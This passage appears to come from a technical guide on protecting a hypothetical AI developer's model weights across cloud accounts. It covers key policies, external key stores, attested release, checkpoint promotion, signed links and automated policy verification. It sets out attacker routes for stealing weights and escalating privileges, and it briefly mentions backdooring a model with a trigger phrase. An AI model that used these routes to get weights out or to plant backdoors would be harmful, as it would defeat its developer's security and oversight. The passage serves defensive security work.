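This key policy lets only eval-loader decrypt, so it would still protect the weights if the bucket's policy allowed the whole evaluation account and an engineer gave eval-reader access to "all buckets". The researchers' requests would pass the bucket's checks but fail at decryption. If the key's policy also allowed the whole evaluation account, the key's protection would depend on that account's administrators. An engineer who gave eval-reader access to "all buckets and all keys" would then let all 200 researchers read the weights.

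By default, AWS gives a new encryption key a policy that trusts the whole account it belongs to, partly so that administrators don't lock themselves out. Anyone who can edit permissions in the key account can then give themselves permission to use the key. The developer should replace this rule with one that allows only named roles to use the key, and require two people to approve changes to the policy.

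AWS also has grants, which are permissions on a key that don't appear in its policy. AWS services use them routinely. For example, AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* describes a grant request each time a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a virtual machine. The key team could use a grant to give access to the custody member in the fourth rule, but the team would have to remember to revoke it, because grants don't expire on their own. Anyone reviewing access to the key has to list its grants as well as read its policy.

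Keeping the keys in a separate account also fails to protect the weights if one person works on both the key team and the custody team. The key team has only three members, so the developer might ask a custody team member to cover for one who is on leave. That person could change the key's policy, decrypt the files and change the policy back. At LastPass, attackers obtained both keys and storage credentials through one engineer. An administrator of the AWS management account could have the same access without belonging to either team, because accounts created from the management account normally include an administrator role that it can assume. The developer should remove that role from both the weights account and the key account.

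A key administrator acting alone can still destroy the key, which would make every file encrypted under it unreadable. AWS makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a standard KMS key, and the security team should receive an alert as soon as someone schedules a deletion.

### Keys held outside the cloud

The provider operates the hardware that holds keys in the key account. A customer that doesn't want to rely on the provider alone can keep a key in an external key manager, which may be a hardware security module in its own building or a service run by another company. On AWS, this arrangement is called an external key store. It also needs a proxy, software that the customer runs to pass requests between KMS and the key manager. According to AWS's *External key stores*, opening a file works roughly like this:

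1. The storage service sends the encrypted data key to KMS, as usual.
2. KMS signs a request and sends it to the proxy with the encrypted data key and the ID of the external key.
3. The proxy checks the signature. It can also apply the customer's own rules about which principals may use the key.
4. The key manager removes the outer layer of encryption and returns the result through the proxy.
5. KMS removes the inner layer with a key of its own and gives the data key to the storage service.

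With two layers of encryption, neither AWS nor the developer can decrypt the data key alone. The developer also gets its own log of every request, and can disconnect the key manager to stop new decryptions. Some AWS services keep data keys in memory for a while, so files already in use may stay readable.

Google's Cloud External Key Manager also requires both an internal and an external key. It works with Google's ordinary storage buckets and with Managed Lustre, a fast file system. Customers can combine it with Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason code to every request to use a key. The developer could allow requests that serve its own jobs and refuse those from Google staff handling a support case.

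Google Cloud limits Key Access Justifications to customers of Assured Workloads, a product for regulated data, and exempts some features of virtual machines and disks, according to its *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. The justification codes come from Google's own systems, so they should help against an employee who uses the normal tools but much less against someone who can alter those systems. Google Cloud also warns that denying requests its services make for their own operation reduces reliability and makes it harder to recover from outages.

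Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes Azure's newer equivalent, which customers have to request through their Microsoft account team. It builds on Managed HSM, which gives each customer a dedicated group of hardware security modules. When a service needs to decrypt a data key, Managed HSM forwards the request through a proxy to the customer's hardware and returns the result. The feature covers only stored data, in services that already support keys from Managed HSM.

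Even without an external key, Managed HSM keeps its own list of who may use each key, separate from Azure's role assignments. That list would probably not have stopped Storm-0501, the group that made itself Owner of a victim's subscriptions, from reading encrypted storage. The storage service would already have had permission to use the key and would have decrypted files for the new owner.

### Speed limits and outages

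| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for each request | 250 milliseconds | 150 milliseconds | 250 milliseconds |
| Who keeps the outside key manager running | The customer | The customer or a partner | The customer or a partner |
| Status | Available | Available | Preview, on request |

The AWS limit comes from AWS's *Create an external key store*, which also recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less and at least two copies of the key manager. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* gives the 150-millisecond limit and recommends at least two copies, each on three or more machines. The Azure figure is from Securosys, which makes hardware security modules and has written a proxy for Azure.

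The number of requests could matter more than the speed of each one. AWS allows 1,800 requests a second for each external key store, and it contradicts itself on whether a customer can raise that limit. Google Cloud's *Quotas* lists a default of 10,000 tokens a second for external keys. Each operation uses 100 tokens, so the default limit is 100 operations a second.

If 200 groups of inference servers restart together and each loads 1,000 files, they generate 200,000 requests. An AWS external key store would need almost two minutes to handle them. With Google's default limit, this would take about 33 minutes if the storage service made one request per file. An ordinary KMS key in one of AWS's slower regions could handle them in 20 seconds. All the accounts that use the AWS external key store also share its limit, so a restart of the public service could delay the training run's checkpoints.

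If the outside key manager failed completely, the training run would not stop immediately, because the weights are already unencrypted in the processors' memory and the job doesn't need a key to keep calculating. Disks already attached also keep working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that a disk's data key stays in the host's hardware until someone detaches the disk.

Saving the next checkpoint to a bucket would fail, though, because each new file needs a new data key. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting external key stores*, AWS retries automatically if the proxy has been reliable over a five-minute period, and otherwise returns an error. These retries may hide a brief fault, but the job's own software would have to handle a longer one, perhaps by saving to a disk that is already attached.

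The worst case is a crash while the key manager is down, because the run could not load its last checkpoint until the key manager was working again. Thousands of processors would sit idle in the meantime, and the developer would lose the work done since that checkpoint. If interruptions came at random and as often as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a three-hour outage would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one.

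The outage could also last indefinitely if the proxy ran on cloud machines whose disks were encrypted with the external key. After a restart, the machines could not open their disks without the proxy, which itself runs on those machines. AWS warns customers to check for such circular dependencies.

Losing the external key would be worse than an outage, because nobody could recover the weights. Google Cloud recommends keeping copies of external keys in several places, with offline backups of the most valuable keys. Each copy needs as much protection as the original. On AWS, a backup of the external key doesn't help if an administrator deletes the matching KMS key, because a new KMS key can't decrypt the old files.

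Both AWS and Microsoft advise most customers against external keys. They have a commercial interest in selling their own key services, but their argument applies to the hypothetical developer. A stolen eval-loader credential works just as well with an external key, unless the proxy's rules block it. An external key mainly protects the developer against the provider's staff, or against a government that orders the provider to hand over stored data. If the developer is worried about either, it could use an external key for finished models in the weights account and an ordinary KMS key for the running job's checkpoints. AWS also suggests importing a key into KMS with a very short expiry, which might give similar control with less risk of an outage, but the developer has to trust AWS with the key while it is in KMS.

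### Releasing a key only to approved software

The key policies so far check which role makes a request, but not what software is using the role. In attested key release, a machine has to prove what it is running before it receives a key:

1. As the machine starts, its security hardware computes a measurement, a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key.
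3. The machine sends the statement to the key service with the encrypted data key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with an approved list.
5. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the machine's public key, so only that machine can open it.

The machine has to request the data key itself, so the developer needs client-side encryption. With ordinary storage encryption on AWS, the storage service requests the key and the machine never handles it.

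AWS already ties keys to particular hardware when it attaches an encrypted disk. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* explains that KMS encrypts the disk's data key so that only one host server can decrypt it. Someone who intercepts the encrypted key can't use it, but this process doesn't check the customer's software.

Attested release could block the three-step path from the research sandbox to the weights. The intruder's new machine would have the right role, eval-loader, but its software would have the wrong measurement, so the key service would not release the key. Starting a machine with the approved software instead would help the intruder only if that software had a flaw, let people log in or ran code that researchers submitted.

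Support for attestation has developed more slowly on machines with GPUs, the processors that run large models, than on machines without them. AWS's first version, Nitro Enclaves, runs software in an isolated compartment that has no access to a GPU. In 2025, AWS extended attestation to whole virtual machines, including some with GPUs. Azure began selling attested machines with a single Nvidia H100 GPU in 2024, and Google Cloud has also offered them.

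The hypothetical model would not fit on one GPU. The H100 in Azure's machine has 94 gigabytes of memory, so the 0.5 TB version needs at least six and the 2 TB version at least 22, before counting the memory the model uses while it runs. The weights and intermediate results would have to travel between GPUs over connections that also need protection. Nvidia designed its later Blackwell GPUs to encrypt these links. Before relying on attested release for a model this size, the developer should test it on the exact machines it plans to use, with the full number of GPUs.

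Approving the software is also difficult, because researchers change training code every day and each change to the measured software produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve. The developer could measure only a stable base system and load the training code afterwards, but the measurement would then not cover the code that handles the weights. Whoever controls the list of approved measurements can approve any program, so the people who build the software should not also maintain the list.

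### Weights in use are not encrypted

A model can't normally run on encrypted weights. Once eval-loader finishes loading, the evaluation machines hold all 2 TB in usable form, and an intruder who controls the program there can copy the weights without another request to the key account. So can an attacker who gets malicious code into the inference program. The request to KMS would come from a permitted role, and attestation would succeed if somebody had approved the altered program. Google Cloud states this limit for its reason codes, which govern only the moment when stored data comes into use.

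Some attested machines also encrypt their memory, which protects the weights from the provider's staff and from other software on the same host, but not from the program that is supposed to use them.

The table applies to a developer that uses AWS, keeps its external key with a separate team and has a third team approve software for attested release.

| Attacker | Key account | External key | Attested release |
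|---|---|---|---|
| Weights administrator acting alone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Key administrator acting alone | Can't read the weights, but can destroy the key | Same | Same |
| One person with both jobs | Not stopped | Stopped only if the proxy's rules refuse the request | Stopped |
| Provider employee who copies stored files | Stopped unless the employee can also use KMS | Stopped | Stopped unless the employee can also bypass KMS's checks |
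| Intruder who starts a machine with eval-loader | Not stopped | Not stopped unless the proxy's rules refuse the request | Stopped if the software isn't approved |
| Intruder who controls a job that has loaded the weights | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The developer should start with the key account, because it costs little and stops an administrator acting alone from reading the weights. Attested release would then be most useful in the evaluation account, where the program that loads the model changes rarely and 200 researchers can start tests. In the training account, where the code changes daily and the weights stay in memory for months, the developer has to rely more on code review and limits on outgoing data.

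## Moving checkpoints between training, evaluation and inference accounts

Limits on outgoing data need an exception for deliberate model transfers. The developer must copy a finished checkpoint from the training account to the weights account, then to the evaluation account for testing and, if they release it, to the inference account. Approved copying of a checkpoint between accounts is called promotion.

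A checkpoint is most vulnerable when it is copied between accounts, because copying requires a legitimate route for the whole checkpoint. Some role must be able to read and decrypt all 2 TB, and the connection must be fast enough to transfer it. An attacker who takes over that role can use the same route without violating any access rule.

### How quickly a whole model can leave

The developer's 2 TB of weights take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. At 400 gigabits a second, a speed typical of links between machines in an AI data center, they take far less:

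16,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits a second = 40 seconds

Suppose a theft starts at 6 p.m. and an analyst reads the alert at 9 the next morning. In those 15 hours, a thief could take the full 2 TB at only 300 megabits a second, or the 0.5 TB version at 75 megabits a second, a speed many home internet connections reach.

The developer therefore needs software that blocks an unapproved transfer without waiting for a person. If the software took one minute to react, a thief copying at 10 gigabits a second would get less than 4% of the weights, but one copying at 400 gigabits a second would get all of them.

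Limits on a machine's outgoing traffic may not prevent theft, because storage services can copy files directly from one bucket to another. Someone with permission to read the weights could request a copy into a bucket in their own cloud account, and the data would never pass through the developer's machines. On AWS, a service control policy can prevent this by denying the developer's principals access to buckets outside the organization.

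### One promotion, step by step

Suppose the developer wants to release a tested 2 TB model, stored as 1,000 files, on AWS. The inference account's role for reading weights could be called "inference-loader".

1. **Request.** A member of the custody team asks to promote the model. The request gives the destination, the reason and a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one.
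2. **Second approval.** Another custody member checks that the evaluation account tested files with the same hashes, then signs the approval with a hardware key.
3. **Time-limited role.** The custody team adds a rule to the weights bucket's policy that lets inference-loader read those 1,000 files for 45 minutes. The key's policy already lets the role decrypt them.
4. **Copy.** A job in the inference account takes on the role and asks the storage service to copy the files into the inference bucket.
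5. **Re-encryption.** The storage service decrypts each file and encrypts the copy under a different wrapping key, which the key team keeps for the inference account.
6. **Hash and signature.** A program in the inference account computes the hashes of the copies and compares them with a signed list from the training account. If anything differs, it deletes the copies.
7. **Log entry.** The log archive receives the request, the approval, the hashes and the times.
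8. **Removal of access.** The rule expires and a custody member deletes it. Someone then tries to read a file as inference-loader, and the attempt should fail.

A separate wrapping key for the inference account's copy lets the key team shut off that copy after a break-in to the account without affecting the original. Re-encrypting the checkpoint changes the stored data, so the hashes have to be computed from the decrypted contents.

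Unlike a hash alone, a signature stops an attacker who can replace both the files and the list of hashes, provided the attacker can't use the training account's signing key. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is harmless, because an intruder who controlled the training job could have it sign a bad model.

If customers will use the 4-bit version, the evaluation account has to test that version. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produces new files with new hashes, so the second approver could not match them to the hashes from tests of the 16-bit model.

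The time limit is a fairly weak control here. At 10 gigabits a second, 45 minutes is enough to copy about 3.4 TB, and the inference account keeps the released model afterwards. The list of files matters more because it prevents inference-loader from reading the next, unreleased model.

The developer can also compare the approval with the key account's log. If the job reads each file once, the log should show about 1,000 decryptions. Two thousand could mean somebody made a second copy. Any decryption without a matching approval should trigger an automatic block.

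### Push, pull and a staging account

Either the source account or the destination account can copy the checkpoint. In a push, a role in the source account writes to the destination's bucket. In a pull, a role in the destination account reads from the source's bucket. The developer can also put a staging account between them, so that the source pushes files in and the destination pulls them out.

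| | Push | Pull | Staging account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the source must allow | Nothing to outsiders | A destination role may read its files | Nothing to outsiders |
| What the destination must allow | A source role may write to its bucket | Nothing to outsiders | Nothing to outsiders |
| What the staging account must allow | – | – | The source may write and the destination may read |
| What an intruder in the source can do | Put a file directly into the destination | Alter a file that the destination later fetches | Put a bad file into staging |
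| What an intruder in the destination can do | Nothing in the source | Read everything the source allows | Read everything in staging |
| Copies of the model | 2 | 2 | 3, until someone deletes the staged one |

In the ten-account layout, the weights account works much like a staging account. Training adds files to it, while evaluation and inference can only read from it. No role in the inference account therefore needs access to the training account, which holds the next model. An eleventh account for staging would add another copy of the weights to protect.

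Copies into the weights account can be automatic because they move the model somewhere better protected, but the training account shouldn't be able to replace an old checkpoint there. On AWS, permission to save a file normally includes permission to overwrite one with the same name, so the bucket policy should require uploads to fail if the name is already in use.

### Replication and model import on AWS

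AWS can automate the push with replication, which copies new files from one bucket to another. According to AWS's *Setting up permissions*, the owner of the destination bucket must give the source bucket's owner permission to replicate into it. By default, the source bucket's owner owns the copies. AWS's *Changing the replica owner* explains that a customer can transfer ownership to the destination account, for example to restrict access to the copies. The hypothetical developer should do this. Otherwise, the training account would own files that the custody team is supposed to control.

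AWS's *Copy data from an S3 bucket to another account and Region* tells customers to select all the additional replication options. One of them replicates delete markers, which hide a file after someone deletes it. The developer should leave that option off, because otherwise an intruder who deleted a checkpoint in the training account would also hide the custody team's copy.

For pulls, AWS publishes instructions for bringing a customer's own model into Bedrock. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* covers the case where the files belong to a different account:

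1. The account that owns the bucket lets one import role in the hosting account list and read the files.
2. If the owner encrypted the files with its own key, the key's policy lets the same role decrypt them.
3. The hosting account gives the role matching permissions, but only for buckets that belong to the expected account. This also stops the role from fetching a model from a stranger's bucket.
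4. The role's trust policy lets Bedrock take it on. A condition can limit this to import jobs in the hosting account, as AWS recommends against confused deputies.
5. Bedrock imports the model. The hosting account can choose its own key to encrypt the imported copy, according to AWS's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (2025).

These instructions cover the role, the copy and the re-encryption, but not a second approver, a signature check or an end date. Anyone who can start an import job with that role can therefore fetch the model at any time. AWS stores the imported copy in an account that it manages.

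The hypothetical developer couldn't use the service because its model is too large. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* gives a limit of 200 gigabytes for text models, and even the 4-bit version is two and a half times that size. The developer could still copy the arrangement of permissions for its own inference servers.

### Service perimeters on Google Cloud

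On Google Cloud, a customer can use VPC Service Controls to put a service perimeter around a group of projects. Google Cloud explains that its managed services communicate freely inside the perimeter, but requests can't cross it by default. A copy between two buckets therefore fails if only one of them is inside the perimeter.

Perimeters work independently of roles, so they can limit the damage if someone mistakenly grants all 200 researchers a reading role on the production folder. The researchers would inherit permission to read the weights, but if the weights project had its own perimeter, their requests from outside it would still fail.

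Promoting a checkpoint moves it across the perimeter, which requires ingress and egress rules. Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* defines these terms by the direction of the request, whichever way the data moves. A download from inside the perimeter by someone outside it therefore counts as ingress. An engineer who assumes that blocking egress prevents all downloads could leave the weights exposed through a loose ingress rule.

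If the weights and inference projects have separate perimeters and a job in the inference project pulls the files, the developer needs three rules:

- an egress rule on the inference perimeter, so that the job can reach the weights project
- an ingress rule on the weights perimeter, so that the job can get in
- an egress rule on the weights perimeter, because the copy also involves a bucket outside it

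An engineer can limit each rule to one service account, particular storage operations and one project. The identity type "ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT" is much broader and includes even service accounts from other organizations. An egress rule can list the networks that requests may come from, but Google ignores the list unless the engineer turns on source restriction. A perimeter bridge, another way to connect two perimeters, gives both sides equal access, so the inference project could request files whenever its roles allowed.

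Google offers a dry-run mode that logs what a perimeter would block without blocking it. The developer could use it to test a promotion before enforcing the rules. Perimeters don't block access to other companies' services on the internet, so a compromised job that had read the weights could still upload them to an outside website unless network limits stopped it.

### Signed links on Azure and the 38 TB exposure

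Azure customers can share stored files with a shared access signature (SAS), a web link that itself grants access. The link specifies the files, the allowed actions and an expiry time, and a signature prevents anyone from changing those terms. According to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*, a client needs only the link to make a request. An ordinary SAS link therefore works for anyone who has it, even if they use a different Azure subscription or don't have one.

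A link created to share models can also expose private files in the same storage account (a container for data within a subscription). Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes a link that Microsoft's AI researchers published on GitHub so that people could download open-source image-recognition models. Wiz, a security company, found in June 2023 that the link gave access to the whole storage account, including another 38 TB of private files. These included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

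The link also allowed full control, so anyone who had it could delete or overwrite files. It first appeared on GitHub in July 2020, set to expire in October 2021. When that date passed, somebody extended the expiry to 2051. Microsoft canceled the link two days after Wiz reported it, almost three years after it first went public.

Microsoft (2023) says the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Its scanner had found the link earlier, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. The storage account was private, so checking its public-access setting would not have revealed the problem. Wiz explains that a user creates this type of link on their own computer, and Azure keeps no record of it. Canceling a link requires replacing the storage account's key, which also cancels every other link signed with that key.

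Azure has safer types of link:

| Type of link | Signed with | Maximum lifetime | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS (the type Microsoft's researchers used) | The storage account's key | None by default | Anyone who has it |
| Service SAS | The storage account's key | None by default | Anyone who has it |
| User delegation SAS | A key tied to the signer's Entra login | 7 days | Anyone who has it |
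| User-bound SAS (preview) | The same | 7 days | One named Entra identity |

ellievail (2026), in *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*, a Microsoft blog post, introduced the user-bound type in February. It would have made the researchers' link useless to strangers, though it doesn't suit files meant for the public.

Microsoft recommends that links last an hour or less. An hour is a sensible limit for small files, but at 10 gigabits a second it is long enough to copy the developer's 2 TB model twice, so the developer shouldn't use links for weights at all. Microsoft also recommends turning off authorization by account key, which disables the first two types of link in the table.

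Turning off the other types takes more care. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* lists the roles that can create one, including the ordinary role for reading files when an administrator assigns it on the whole storage account or at a higher level. An intruder who controlled eval-loader on Azure could then create a link and download the weights from elsewhere, avoiding the evaluation account's limits on outgoing data. The administrator can prevent this by assigning the role only on the container that holds the checkpoint. The storage account should also accept connections only from the developer's own networks.

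AWS and Google Cloud also offer signed links. AWS treats a request made with one as coming from whoever signed it, so a guardrail that blocks callers from other organizations would let it through. A rule that checks which network the request comes from would stop it.

### Poisoned files

An attacker might want to put a file into the inference account rather than take one out. The 38 TB link would have allowed something similar, because anyone could have used it to overwrite files, including the models that Microsoft's researchers were inviting people to download.

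The danger depends partly on the file format. Wiz says those models used pickle, a Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and by design those instructions can make Python run any command. If one of the inference servers opened a malicious pickle file, the attacker's code would run with inference-loader's permissions. The code could read customers' requests and the released weights held in memory.

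Safetensors, the format that AWS requires for model imports, stores a model's weights in a file that contains no code to run. The file starts with a list of the model's tensors (its blocks of numbers), giving each one's name, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, although a bug in the program could still cause trouble. The developer should also check the small files that come with a model, since some include Python code for loading it.

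The training account can convert each checkpoint to safetensors before sending it to the weights account. Models that researchers download from outside aren't secret, so the developer can convert those in the untrusted-code account.

With a format that stores only numbers, loading a checkpoint doesn't give an attacker control of the server, but the model itself can still harm customers. An attacker with access to the training account could train it to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, and evaluation might not reveal the phrase. The signed list of hashes is a good defense against changes made after training, as long as the servers check it every time they load the model. If they checked it only at promotion, an intruder could replace the files afterward.

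### Why reinforcement learning can't wait for approval

The hypothetical developer's RL run sends out new weights 144 times a day, too often for anyone to approve each copy by hand. An approver would also have nothing useful to check, because each update is 2 TB of new, untested weights.

The copying also has to be fast. At 10 gigabits a second, one copy would take longer than the ten minutes between updates. At 400 gigabits a second, it would take 40 seconds, but a thief could use the same link to steal the model just as quickly. Both ends of the link should therefore be in the same account, which is why the ten-account layout puts the machines that generate attempts in the training account. On Google Cloud, the developer could spread the machines over several projects inside one service perimeter. Google Cloud says perimeters can cover both training jobs and model endpoints on its AI platform.

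People can then approve the whole run instead of each update, after reviewing the run's code, the machines it may use and its end date.

| Copy | How often | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Training to weights account | Whenever a checkpoint is worth keeping | Automatic |
| Weights account to evaluation | Up to several times a day | Once for a series of checkpoints from a named run |
| Weights account to inference | Once per release | Two people each time |
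| Between machines in an RL run | Every few minutes | Once for the run |

The machines in an RL run often send new weights from memory to memory without saving a file, so bucket policies, encryption keys and storage logs don't cover those transfers. The developer has to rely on network rules that let the run's machines connect only to one another and to a few approved services.

When customer demand is low, the developer may want to use idle inference servers to generate attempts. Sending the weights to those servers would put an unreleased model in the account with the most outside contact. It would be safer to shut the servers down, erase them and restart them in the training account.

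## Checking by machine that the accounts are isolated

Reading the policies is not a practical way to confirm that the accounts are separate, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of accounts. Trust between accounts has a direction. The evaluation account may be able to act in the training account, for example, when the reverse is not true. Among n accounts there are n × (n − 1) directed pairs:

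- 10 × 9 = 90 pairs for the hypothetical developer
- 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs for a company with sixty accounts

If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each ordered pair of accounts, ten accounts would take about 22 hours and sixty would take 885. Several policies govern access between each pair, including those on the caller, the resource, the encryption key and the organization. A change to any of them could outdate the review.

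### Turning a policy into a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that AWS built to check policies. Some AWS customers had been using scripts that searched policies for risky patterns, such as a wildcard (a symbol that matches any text), but these missed problems because they ignored how the parts of a policy work together. Other customers tried to list every possible request and found there were far too many.

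Zelkova treats a request as a set of unknowns: the principal p, the action a, the resource r and details such as the network address. It turns each statement in a policy into a condition on those unknowns and combines them into one formula:

allowed = (at least one allow statement matches) and not (any deny statement matches)

It then passes the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver can cover all possible requests without trying them one by one.

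Suppose the policy on the developer's weights bucket has a statement for the evaluation account that allows any role whose name starts with "eval-" to read the files. The engineer wrote it this way so that a replacement for eval-loader would work without another edit. The custody team's rule is that eval-loader must be the only role in that account that can read weights. To test the policy, the solver looks for a request that the policy allows and the rule forbids:

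(p starts with "eval-") and (a = read) and (r is in the weights bucket) and (p ≠ "eval-loader")

It finds one in which p is eval-reader, the role that all 200 researchers can use. A request like this, which breaks the rule, is called a counterexample. The engineer might then try several fixes:

| What the policy allows | The solver's result |
|---|---|
| Any role starting with "eval-" | eval-reader can read the weights |
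| The same, except eval-reader | eval-submit can read the weights |
| The same, except eval-reader, eval-submit and eval-test | "eval-a" can read the weights, although nobody has created that role yet |
| Only eval-loader | No request breaks the rule |

The third version would pass a test of every existing role, but anyone who could create a role in the evaluation account could get around it. Breaking the rule under the last version would require p to both equal and not equal "eval-loader". That is impossible, so the solver has proved that this policy follows the rule.

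Some mistakes are hard to see even in a short policy. Backes and colleagues give an example in which a message queue should accept messages from only one source. If the engineer adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, AWS checks the source only when the request includes one, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. Zelkova reports the queue as open to the world.

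Wildcards can make these problems extremely hard in theory, but most real policies are simple enough to check quickly. Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds. Small changes can still slow a solver dramatically, as *CloudSec*, an open-source project, found. If Zelkova runs out of time or can't handle part of a policy, it returns "unknown", which the developer should treat as a failed check.

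### Several policies at once

Zelkova examines one policy at a time, but AWS uses several to decide a request between accounts. Suppose the weights bucket's policy grants access to the whole evaluation account, and the eval-reader role's own policy lets it read all buckets. AWS would let eval-reader read the weights, but a check of the bucket's policy alone would miss this because that policy doesn't name the role. A tool that checked each policy separately and then combined the answers would wrongly report that the weights were safe.

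*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that avoids this mistake. It checks the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for the role's account, and combines the results the way AWS's own software does. The researchers ran about 1,500 tests covering the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes, and the tool agreed with AWS's software in every one.

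A program written to follow AWS's public documentation missed two unusual cases, so an engineer who followed the documentation carefully could also have misjudged some policies. AWS has since changed the documentation.

These results are good evidence that the tool is accurate, but the tests relied on Zelkova to interpret each individual policy correctly. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because AWS's authorization software is private. The tool was also an internal AWS service when the paper appeared.

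### What customers can check on AWS

Customers can use IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that offers three kinds of analysis and is built partly on Zelkova. Most people don't know how to write formal security rules, so the service lists who has access. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that customers then decide which access they intended.

**External access** means access from outside a "zone of trust", which can be one account or the whole organization. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* warns that if the zone is the organization, sharing between its accounts produces no finding. An external analyzer set up this way would not report that the evaluation account could read the weights. The developer should also create one analyzer that trusts only the weights account and another that trusts only the key account. These would report every grant to another account, including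 the intended ones.

**Internal access analysis** identifies which of an organization's own users and roles can access the resources it selects. AWS introduced it in June 2025 (AWS, 2025). The analysis runs daily and accounts for the policies on the users and roles, the policies on the resources, and the guardrail policies. The custody team could use it to list every role that can read the weights bucket. However, AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* lists only certain storage and database resources as supported. Encryption keys and roles are not included, although AWS's external analysis covers both.

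**Unused access** covers roles, passwords and permissions that nobody has used for a set period. AWS identifies these from activity records, so the findings don't prove what access is possible, but they help the developer find permissions to remove.

AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says the external analysis errs toward false alarms rather than missing real access. But the analysis doesn't report access by AWS's own services, so an empty list of findings doesn't rule out the confused deputy problem. It can take up to 30 minutes after a policy changes, and up to 24 hours after a change to a resource control policy. Even 30 minutes is long enough to copy the 2 TB model at 10 gigabits a second.

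The developer therefore also needs to check policies before installing them. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three checks that a deployment pipeline can run:

- whether a new version of a policy allows anything the old one didn't
- whether a policy allows particular actions that the customer has forbidden
- whether a policy makes a resource public

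The first check would catch an engineer's accidental deletion of a condition, but not a mistake already in the old version, so the developer should run the second check on every policy at least once.

### Google Cloud and Azure tools

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer lists which principals have a given permission on a resource, including permissions they inherit from a folder. It can also include principals who could get access by impersonating a service account. It searches existing grants and does not prove the outcome of every possible request. Because Google Cloud permissions are cumulative, a reviewer can still learn much about who has access from the list, but also has to consider conditions and deny policies.

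Google's Policy Simulator replays recent requests under a proposed policy and shows which results would change. Suppose an engineer proposed giving all 200 researchers a reading role on the production folder. If none of them had recently tried to read the weights, the simulation would have no such request to replay and might show no change.

Azure's "check access" page lists the roles that a principal has on a resource. Azure roles can contain wildcards, so a reviewer also has to work out which actions each role covers. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have studied AWS's tools extensively but have done little work on Azure. One exception is Quacky, an open-source tool that measures how permissive AWS and Azure policies are, according to *CloudSec* (2023).

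| Tool | What it shows | Method |
|---|---|---|
| AWS external analysis | Access from outside a chosen account or organization | Logical reasoning about the resource's policies |
| AWS internal analysis | Which users and roles can reach a selected resource | Logical reasoning about all the relevant policies |
| AWS custom policy checks | Whether a policy breaks a rule or adds access | Logical reasoning about one policy |
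| AWS unused access | Permissions nobody has used | List based on past activity |
| Google Policy Analyzer | Who has a permission on a resource | List based on current grants |
| Google Policy Simulator | Which past requests would have a different result | Simulation |
| Azure "check access" | Which roles a principal has | List based on current grants |

### Why a proof can miss a path of several steps

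All of these AWS proofs could succeed while the three-step path from the research sandbox to the weights remained open. The weights bucket would allow only eval-loader, as the rule requires, but a job from the sandbox could start a machine with eval-loader attached. Checking who can read the weights now doesn't show who could later gain that access.

A graph search looks for such paths. The software represents each role as a point and draws an arrow from one role to another if the first can take on the second, attach it to a machine or run commands on a machine that already has it. It then starts at sandbox-job and follows the arrows. Before the developer's fix, the search would go from sandbox-job to eval-submit and then to eval-loader. After the fix, it would reach only eval-test, if there were no other route.

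The search can find only the kinds of arrows its programmers included. Some tools also leave the final judgment to people. WithSecure's *Mapping cloud permissions at scale* describes IAM-Hunter, which gathers permissions from many AWS accounts and looks for dangerous combinations, but can't identify the real problems by itself.

An attacker can also change the graph. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example in which an administrator can manage every role in department 2 except their own. A bucket in the same account allows only department 1 to read its files. Someone who stole the administrator's credentials could proceed as follows:

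1. Create a new role in department 2.
2. Give it permission to change storage policies and read files.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy.
5. Read the files.

A graph of the existing roles would not contain the new one. Shevrin and Margalit therefore use model checking, which follows how a system can change from one step to the next. Their program tracks which roles the attacker controls and what state each policy is in, with rules for how each action changes them. A solver searches for a one-step attack, then a two-step attack, and so on. If the attacker can edit a policy, the program treats the new version as allowing whatever the attacker wants.

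To test the program's speed, the researchers planted a two-step path in data from a large financial institution and ran the search on a laptop. It took 63 seconds with ten accounts and 389 seconds with eighty. Both times are longer than the "under a minute" in the paper's abstract, but short enough for the developer to run the search after every change to its permissions.

The institution's security team then used the program to make 141 requests about real accounts that were not yet in production. The program found at least one path for 99 of the requests. About 60% of the paths had only one step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing. In one case, someone had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing the account number, so a rule meant to deny access had no effect.

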